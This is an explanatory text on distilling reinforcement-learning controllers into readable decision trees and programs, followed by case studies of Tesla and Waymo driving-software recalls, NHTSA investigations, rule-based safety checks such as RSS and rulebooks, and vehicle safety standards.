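A controller trained by trial and error has no table or cost model that determines its action in each state, even if its goal was a precise formula. Engineers can try to write the missing description afterwards by recording what the network does and fitting a decision tree, a short program or a formula to its behavior. This is also distillation, but here the readable version is copied from the network.

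A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Each question compares a measurement with a fixed number. For the greenhouse, a complete tree can be the single question "Is it 2 °C or colder at dusk?", with "heat" for yes and "leave off" for no. This tree has three nodes, one for the question and two for the actions.

### How VIPER builds a tree

VIPER, a method from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), works in rounds:

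1. Run the trained network on the task and record each state it reaches and the action it takes.
2. Draw a sample from this record that favours states where a mistake is costly, and fit a tree to the sample.
3. Run the task again with the tree in control, and record the states it reaches.
4. Compute what the network would do in those states, and add these examples to the record.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then keep the tree that does best in tests.

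Step 3 is necessary because the tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't, and so reaches states that the network never visits. For example, a tree that steers a car too close to a wall needs training examples of how to get away from the wall, and the network's runs may contain none.

For step 2, VIPER gives each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the reward the network can expect from state s, and the last term is the reward it can expect after the worst possible action. Suppose a network steers the robot boat from the previous section:

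| State | Expected reward | After the worst action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Beside the rocks | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Weighting makes the state beside the rocks 85 times as likely to enter the sample, so the tree will probably choose the right action there even if it has few nodes. Without weights, a tree can agree with the network in almost every state and still fail. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy makes a single wrong move and earns nothing, while another is wrong at nearly every step and earns almost the full reward.

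The weights also make the trees smaller. For perfect play in the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes, and the same procedure without weights needed 7,967.

### What Bastani and colleagues proved

| Task | Nodes | Tree's score | What they proved or computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 out of 21 | For five states, how far the measurements can shift before the action changes |
| Simplified Pong against a wall | 31 | 250 out of 250 | The tree never loses, after a repair |
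| Cart-pole: keep a pole upright on a moving cart | 3 | 200 out of 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps |
| Cart-pole: balance the pole in one place | 3, with a formula at each end | 200 out of 200 | The pole returns to upright after a small disturbance |

The result for simplified Pong is the strongest. The proof assumes the ball starts in the upper half of the screen with a minimum vertical speed. The ball must then return to the upper half within 40 steps. If the tree always achieves this, the same argument applies to the next 40 steps, and so on forever.

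The first attempt at the proof failed. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball, although the tree had scored perfectly in 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues found the region where the tree chose a bad action and added a check at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. The proof then succeeded in under five seconds. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked.

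The cart-pole proofs are weaker because they use approximations of the physics, and the first covers only ten steps of a 200-step run. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no model of the game, so they couldn't prove anything about winning. They could still compute the safe shift at each of five states in under three seconds. For a network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of those states and ran out of time on the fifth. Tools for verifying networks have since become much faster, so the gap has probably narrowed.

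### Programs instead of trees

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to extract short programs. Engineers first write a sketch, a template with blanks. For a simulated racing car, the sketch let the program switch between several standard feedback formulas, and a search filled in the conditions and numbers so that the program imitated a trained network.

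The resulting program for the accelerator reads two of the car's 29 sensors. If the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the sensor's scale. Otherwise, it aims for 0.40. Without a sketch, twelve hours of searching found no program that could finish a lap. The search also failed when it learned only from states that the network had visited, which supports VIPER's third step.

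The programs were slower than the network, with lap times 13% longer on an easy track and 45% longer on a harder one. But they finished on all four tracks that neither controller had practised on, while the network crashed on every one. The programs may have finished partly because they drove more slowly.

Verma and colleagues also proved that the program's acceleration command stays between −54.53 and 53.03, but this is of little use because the simulator already cuts commands off at much narrower limits. A second proof shows that the command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next if the engine speed has been nearly constant.

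### How much performance the rules lose

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, turned ten control networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves (the end points that name an action). Five of the results show the range, with higher scores being better:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| Swinging up a two-part pendulum | −84 | −86 |
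| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
| Running robot (Half-Cheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |

Ringer and Tokic suggest that the lander's network had adapted too closely to its training and that the simpler tree generalised better.

Trees small enough to read usually lose more performance. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) extracted trees averaging about 60 nodes. On a task where the controller has to swing up a pendulum and hold it there, the network scored −191 and the extracted tree −1,251. Their own method, SYMPOL, avoids errors from copying a network by training a tree directly with reinforcement learning, and its tree scored −323. But a small tree may still be too simple for the task. On the lunar lander, SYMPOL scored −57 and a network 241.

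One reason for these losses is that an ordinary tree can output only as many different actions as it has leaves. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that a tree copied from a cart-pole network pushes the cart back and forth instead of holding the pole perfectly upright as the network does. The paper therefore also measures how far the pole leans and how often the force changes direction. On a real machine, constant switching could wear out the motor.

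Tasks with many measurements are harder still. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made about 40,000 small copies of trained networks, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks. Some fairly simple copies solved Pong, which the researchers described with 20 numbers, but none solved the submarine game Seaquest, which they described with 180.

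Even an exact tree may be unreadable. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, an engineer can trace a single decision through about ten questions, but would have to read all 1,023 questions to know everything the tree does. Ringer and Tokic therefore prune their trees and record every change and its effect on the score. One of their methods removes the least-used branches first and undoes a removal if the score falls too far. This is risky for safety, because a branch that handles an emergency is rarely used. Removing it lowers the score only if the emergency happens during the test runs.

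### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write control programs without a trained network to imitate. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) describes a method in which a model examines images of a program's behaviour, identifies failures and proposes improved versions. On two standard control tasks, the resulting programs did about as well as PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

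Such methods often rely on the language model to also set the numerical values in the program. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) argues that this often gives poor performance, and adds a separate search for good values. *Code to Control* (2026) also combines a program written by a language model with numerical tuning. On three Atari games, its programs beat PPO even after 20 million steps of PPO training. They chose an action in 11.4 microseconds, compared with 76.5 for PPO's network.

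Engineers can trace every action of such a controller to a line of code, but that line is there because it raised the score in trials. The rules that Gallego's compiler generates for a game instead start from a task that someone declared.

### Replacing the network or describing it

If engineers install the extracted rules in place of the network, the network serves only as a design aid. The proofs then apply to the controller in service, and the network's faults matter only if the rules have copied them. The repaired Pong tree is an example. However, engineers would lose the repair if they retrained the network and extracted a new tree, just as they would lose a patch to a network by retraining it.

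If the network stays in service, the rules only describe it, and a proof about the rules doesn't apply to the network. The fault in the first Pong tree, for example, was not in the network. Bastani and colleagues point out that the network could have had other faults that they had no way of finding.

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of extracted rules as the share of states in which the rules and the network choose the same action, which *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) calls distillation accuracy. Even 99% may be too low. If a controller acts ten times a second, the rules would still disagree with the network about once every ten seconds, and those errors could be concentrated in emergencies.

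Agreement is also a poor guide to performance. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) copied a lunar-lander network in two ways. A tree agreed with the network in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of its reward, while a set of formulas agreed in 73% of states and earned 198.4%. The paper's main measure is therefore reward. That makes sense for a replacement, but formulas that earn nearly twice the network's reward clearly do not describe the same behaviour.

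Engineers could get stronger evidence for trees in which each question concerns a single measurement, because each leaf then covers a box of states. A verification program could check whether the network takes the leaf's action everywhere in that box, much as Damour and colleagues did with the collision-avoidance table. The boxes that fail would show where the tree describes the network incorrectly.

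Extracted rules can also be hard to understand because of the terms they use. Qian and colleagues' trees for the game Ms. Pac-Man test, for example, whether "feature 13" is at most 0.81, where feature 13 is a number computed by another network and has no known meaning. Language models can explain rules in plain English, but this adds another description that may be wrong. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which extracts rules for scheduling jobs, suggests checking that an explanation mentions only quantities in the rule and gets their plus and minus signs right.

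### What an independent requirement adds

Extracted rules describe what a controller does, which may differ from what anyone wanted. One of Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man networks played very poorly, choosing the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. The tree extracted from it has a single leaf with that action, so it agrees with the network perfectly.

The fault was less obvious in the balancing cart-pole task. Bastani and colleagues first extracted a tree that earned a perfect reward, but neither the tree nor the network reliably brought the pole back to upright. The tree had reproduced an error in the specification, because the reward required only that the pole not fall below a certain height. They found the error by testing for stability, a requirement taken from control theory rather than from the network. They then extracted a new tree from a conventional controller designed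 to be stable.

Engineers can also apply a safety requirement during extraction. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Zhu and colleagues that searches for a program that stays close to the network but avoids unsafe states. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extracts rules for controlling radio networks, uses a separate shield to limit combinations of actions. Both methods require someone to specify what is unsafe. Kohler and colleagues used 500 random verification questions per task to measure how long verification takes, and they call choosing questions that cover every risk an open problem.

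Supporters of extraction can reply that readable rules help people notice requirements they forgot to write down. In an example from Marton and colleagues, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava, and it succeeded every time. Its tree showed that it had learned to follow the wall and not step into lava, but not to look for the goal, which was always in the same corner. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random layouts, the new tree showed that it had learned to look for the goal.

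They could spot the fault because they knew the task. They were comparing the tree with a requirement, even though they hadn't written it as a formula. They had also chosen a test environment designed to expose this kind of failure, and their tree was the controller itself. If the tree had been an inaccurate copy of a network, a reader couldn't have told whether the fault was in the network or only in the copy.

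### Whether people find the faults

Most user studies of readable controllers test whether people can predict the next action. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people predicted what a decision tree, a list of rules and a small network would do with a cart-pole. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 participants predicted actions and also had to spot false statements in the explanations. Qian and colleagues asked 50 people four questions about a Ms. Pac-Man tree and asked how much they trusted it. The published questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree starts with feature 13, so participants probably used a different version of the tree.

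An auditor has to notice when a controller's action is wrong, which is a different skill from predicting the action. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this skill in experiments with 3,800 people, using apartment prices instead of controllers. Everyone saw the same price estimates, but only some saw the formula behind them. People who saw a short formula were better at predicting its estimates. In the first experiment, however, people who saw a formula were less likely to correct estimates that were far too high for unusual apartments, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

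Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the unusual features. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out which apartments were unusual, and the difference almost disappeared. Someone reviewing a tree with hundreds of nodes may need similar help, such as a list of dangerous situations and the action each one requires.

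## Driving systems with written rules and with retrained networks

In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their software could let them roll through stop signs. The software was Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. Tesla described the function in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a form that manufacturers submit to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A car could pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping if seven conditions were met:

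1. The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition was false, the car was supposed to stop completely. The software worked as designed, but the design violated traffic law. Tesla knew exactly where to find this error in the specification.

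The function had been in use since October 2020. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022, decided on a recall the day after the second meeting, and planned to start sending out new software in early February. The new version disabled the function. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to it.

Engineers can read the code to confirm that nothing in it still allows the car to roll through a stop sign. The car could still fail to stop if it missed the sign or braked too late. Fortune (2023) reported that a recall of 362,758 Teslas a year later again listed failures to come to a complete stop, along with driving straight on from turn-only lanes. The later failures may have had a different cause.

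### How engineers correct a network trained on driving

Tesla's release notes for version 12 of FSD, from 2024, describe a single network trained on millions of video clips, which replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. If such a network rolls through stop signs, there may be no list of conditions to delete. Engineers typically correct it in five steps:

1. Find examples. They search recorded drives for the failure and for similar situations that the car or a human driver handled correctly.
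2. Change the training data. They add good examples, remove bad ones, or give some examples more weight.
3. Retrain the network.
4. Replay the failures in simulation, together with many ordinary drives, and compare the new network with the old one.
5. Release the new version to a few cars, watch the results, and then send it to the rest.

The second step replaces the edit to a requirement. Somebody still decides that cars must stop, but that decision reaches the network only through the choice of examples. In the simplest case, training minimises a weighted sum of errors:

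Σ wᵢ · error(network's action in clip i, recorded action in clip i)

Suppose the data contain 1,000 clips of drivers at empty all-way stops, and 700 of those drivers rolled through. A network that reproduces this mixture will stop completely 30% of the time. Giving more weight to the 300 good clips changes the mixture:

| Weight on each full stop | Calculation | Share of full stops |
|---|---|---|
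| 1 | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| 10 | 3,000 / 3,700 | 81% |
| 231 | 69,300 / 70,000 | 99% |
| 2,331 | 699,300 / 700,000 | 99.9% |

No weight brings the share to 100%. Deleting all 700 bad clips would, but only in the training data. The car would still reach intersections unlike any in the clips, where the network might apply what it had learned from give-way signs. The correction can also make the car stop where it shouldn't, one of the side effects of retraining discussed earlier.

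Engineers can't point to a rule that the retrained network applies at every stop sign, so they measure how often the car stops. By the formula for clean runs, showing with 95% confidence that a car runs fewer than one in 100,000 red lights takes about 300,000 red lights without a failure. Simulation can supply that many trials, but when engineers replay a recorded drive, the other cars often just repeat their recorded movements. If the new network brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may hit the test car, although a real driver would have slowed down.

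### Tesla's red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) covers 2,882,566 cars and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. The incidents injured 23 people and killed no one. Most reports describe cars driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven into the intersection while the light was still red.

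Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action there, but doesn't say what Tesla did. If Tesla corrected a map, the correction would work like an entry in the safety net of a collision-avoidance network, fixing one known place and leaving similar places unchanged. If Tesla retrained a network, its cars' driving at other intersections might also have improved or worsened.

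NHTSA's documents don't describe how FSD makes its decisions, and the investigation covers versions from both before and after the change Tesla described in 2024. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla how the system works, including what it does when map and camera data conflict. By then NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports.

For each crash, the letter requests a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should show how the system classified the traffic light, whether that was accurate, and what the system planned to do. An investigator could then distinguish a car that misclassified a red light as green from one that classified it correctly but proceeded anyway. These faults need different corrections, even if the same network produced both.

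NHTSA also asks for a list of every related software change, with its expected or actual effect on the number of violations. For the rolling stop, it was enough to say that the function had been disabled. Here the agency treats a change as a way to reduce the rate of violations, and it separately asks how consistently the system obeys each kind of traffic law.

Even finding the failures took Tesla a long time. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records Tesla's explanation that keyword searches turned up many unrelated reports. In January 2026, 8,313 records still needed manual review. Tesla could process about 300 a day, so the review would take about 28 days. It expected to analyse ten confirmed incidents a week.

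NHTSA later gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to deliver its lists of tests and software changes, and set a final deadline of 17 April for the crash details. The investigation appears to be still open in December 2026. A separate investigation, into how FSD performs in poor visibility, has advanced to an engineering analysis. In October, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless Robotaxis speed in school zones, according to its *ODI Resume* (2026).

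Regulators can close an investigation without anyone showing that the behaviour has stopped. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the investigation because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm, according to NHTSA. US law requires drivers to stay stopped until the bus withdraws its signals.

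Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December and gave an unusually specific cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. Based on the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off.

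Each part had a sensible purpose, and the fault appeared only when engineers changed one of them. The report doesn't specify whether the prediction method is a trained network, but retraining a network could easily have the same effect. A test of the predictor alone might even have shown an improvement.

Waymo updated the software on every car between 5 and 17 November. The update was meant to keep cars from prioritising moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. This description makes the fix sound like an edit to a readable specification, changing which aim outranks the other. Waymo also changed other aspects of how the cars behave around school buses.

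Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after Waymo had said the problem was solved. Some of these cars may still have been waiting for the update, but The Washington Times (2025) reported at least three violations after the update was complete. By late January the district had documented 23 in total, according to Education Week (2026).

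At least one of the later cases had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Ranking the school-bus rule first couldn't have prevented this, because the assistant had indicated that the rule didn't apply.

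Five human drivers passed the same bus while it was stopped, which makes it easy to believe Waymo's earlier statement to reporters that its update made the cars better than human drivers in such situations. But the law applies to every stopped bus, so a car that passes them less often than human drivers do still breaks the law each time.

The rate of citations per stopped school bus is hard to work out because the recall report doesn't give the number of stopped buses the cars met. Waymo linked 12 citations to the original fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week, so they received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, but very few of those miles included a stopped school bus. If the cars met 5,000 such buses in that time, they were cited at about one in 400, and if they met 50,000, at about one in 4,000.

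On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it.

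Waymo has had similar trouble with closed roads. In June it issued a recall after its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles twice, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

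*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the freeway recall covers 11 such entries and has no final fix yet, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. Waymo has narrowed the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. This restriction is as easy to read and check as Tesla's disabled function, but it means Waymo cannot offer any trip that needs a freeway.

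### Written rules around a learned planner

Many developers want to keep some rules explicit even if a network does most of the driving. The best-known proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. It defines, among other things, the distance a car must keep from the one in front:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

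Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ the speed of the car in front. The car behind may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at B at most. If both drive at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

An engineer can trace each term in the safe-distance formula to an assumption and change it. If worn tyres limit the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the safe distance is about 59 metres, and a car that still keeps 40 metres is too close because its model overestimates its braking.

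A separate checker can apply this formula to whatever a learned planner proposes, and brake if the plan is unsafe. The checker works much like the shields described earlier, but it would have missed most of the failures in this section. A car that runs a red light at an empty intersection, or passes a school bus when no child is near, still keeps a safe distance from everybody. RSS's rule about limited visibility might have slowed the car beside the bus without making it wait.

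Rulebooks, proposed in 2019 by Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy, can include traffic law as well. Each rule gives a planned movement a score for how badly it breaks that rule, and the designers rank the rules. A plan that does better on a higher rule wins, whatever happens lower down. With invented scores, a Waymo car's choice behind a school bus might look like this:

| Plan | Seconds spent passing a stopped school bus | Seconds spent blocking the bus | Sum, with passing weighted 4 to 1 |
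|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Drive on | 4 | 0 | 16 |

A planner that minimises the weighted sum drives on, but if the school-bus rule ranks first, the car waits, even if it blocks the bus for an hour. The remedy Waymo describes resembles ranking that rule first, although the company doesn't say that it uses a rulebook.

Written rules and retrained networks both need correct facts. A rulebook would also have let the car pass the bus in January if the software had accepted the assistant's answer. To catch that error, a checker would need its own way of recognising the flashing lights, and probably a rule that the car stays stopped when the checker and the assistant disagree. Closed lanes and police hand signals raise the same problem. A rule against entering a closed lane is easy to write, but the car still has to recognise that a few cones mean the lane is closed.

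Experiments in simulated traffic weakly support a mixed approach. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found that a fairly simple rule-based planner drove through recorded city traffic better than the learned planners of the time, although the learned planners were better at predicting what the human driver had done. In 2024, Hallgarten and colleagues tested harder scenes, including blocked lanes and accidents, and neither kind of planner handled them safely. They got their best results when a language model chose the manoeuvre and a rule-based planner carried it out. Learned planners have improved since then, so a new comparison could give different results.

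Makers of end-to-end systems, in which a network turns camera images into steering, reply that written rules don't cover everything that happens in real traffic. In 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, gave the example of a large puddle on a two-lane road. A driver might go through it or briefly use the oncoming lane, depending on how deep it looks and how far ahead the road is clear. Writing a rule for every such case would be impractical. RSS has a related problem in dense traffic, where other drivers will keep moving into a 40-metre following gap, and a car that restores the gap each time falls further back.

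This is a good argument against writing the whole driver by hand, but a weaker one against a short list of prohibitions, since very few situations call for driving through a red light or past a stopped school bus. Even these prohibitions have exceptions, such as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light, but designers can write the exceptions down and argue about them.

### What the standards require

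International standards for road vehicles divide the problem by the type of fault:

| Document | Status | What developers have to connect |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition 2018, third in preparation | Each safety requirement with its source, the design that implements it and the tests that check it |
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Each hazardous behaviour with the situations that trigger it, and with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
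| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 as an interim specification | Safety requirements for an AI component with requirements for its data, and both with tests |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force since 2021, for automated lane-keeping | Safety requirements with the manufacturer's analysis, track and road tests, and reports from cars in use |

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Like the aviation standards, it requires two-way links and has the same difficulty with weights. It would have done little about the rolling stop, because nothing malfunctioned. ISO 21448 fits that case better because it covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the specification is incomplete or the system isn't capable enough. Developers look for triggering situations, test the ones they know, and estimate the risk from those they haven't discovered.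 A typical undiscovered situation is a school bus that leads a waiting car's software to classify the car as in the way.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to machine learning. Under it, a requirement to stay stopped at red lights would lead to dataset requirements, for example that the data include enough red lights at night, in low sun and partly hidden by lorries. Developers then check the data against those requirements and test the trained network. This resembles Aravantinos and Diehl's proposal. The links to the data show that somebody considered low sun and collected examples of it, but tests are still needed to show whether the network learned to stop in those conditions.

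UN Regulation 157 covers only lane-keeping systems, mainly on motorways, and prescribes minimum following distances. In January 2026, a UN working group completed a draft of a much broader regulation and forwarded it for a vote in June. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case, run a safety management system and monitor their vehicles on the road. UN regulations normally take at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so this one is unlikely to apply before 2027.

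None of these documents binds Tesla or Waymo in the United States. The ISO standards are voluntary there, and the country has not joined the UN agreement under which governments approve vehicles before sale. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually asks for the evidence only after something has gone wrong.
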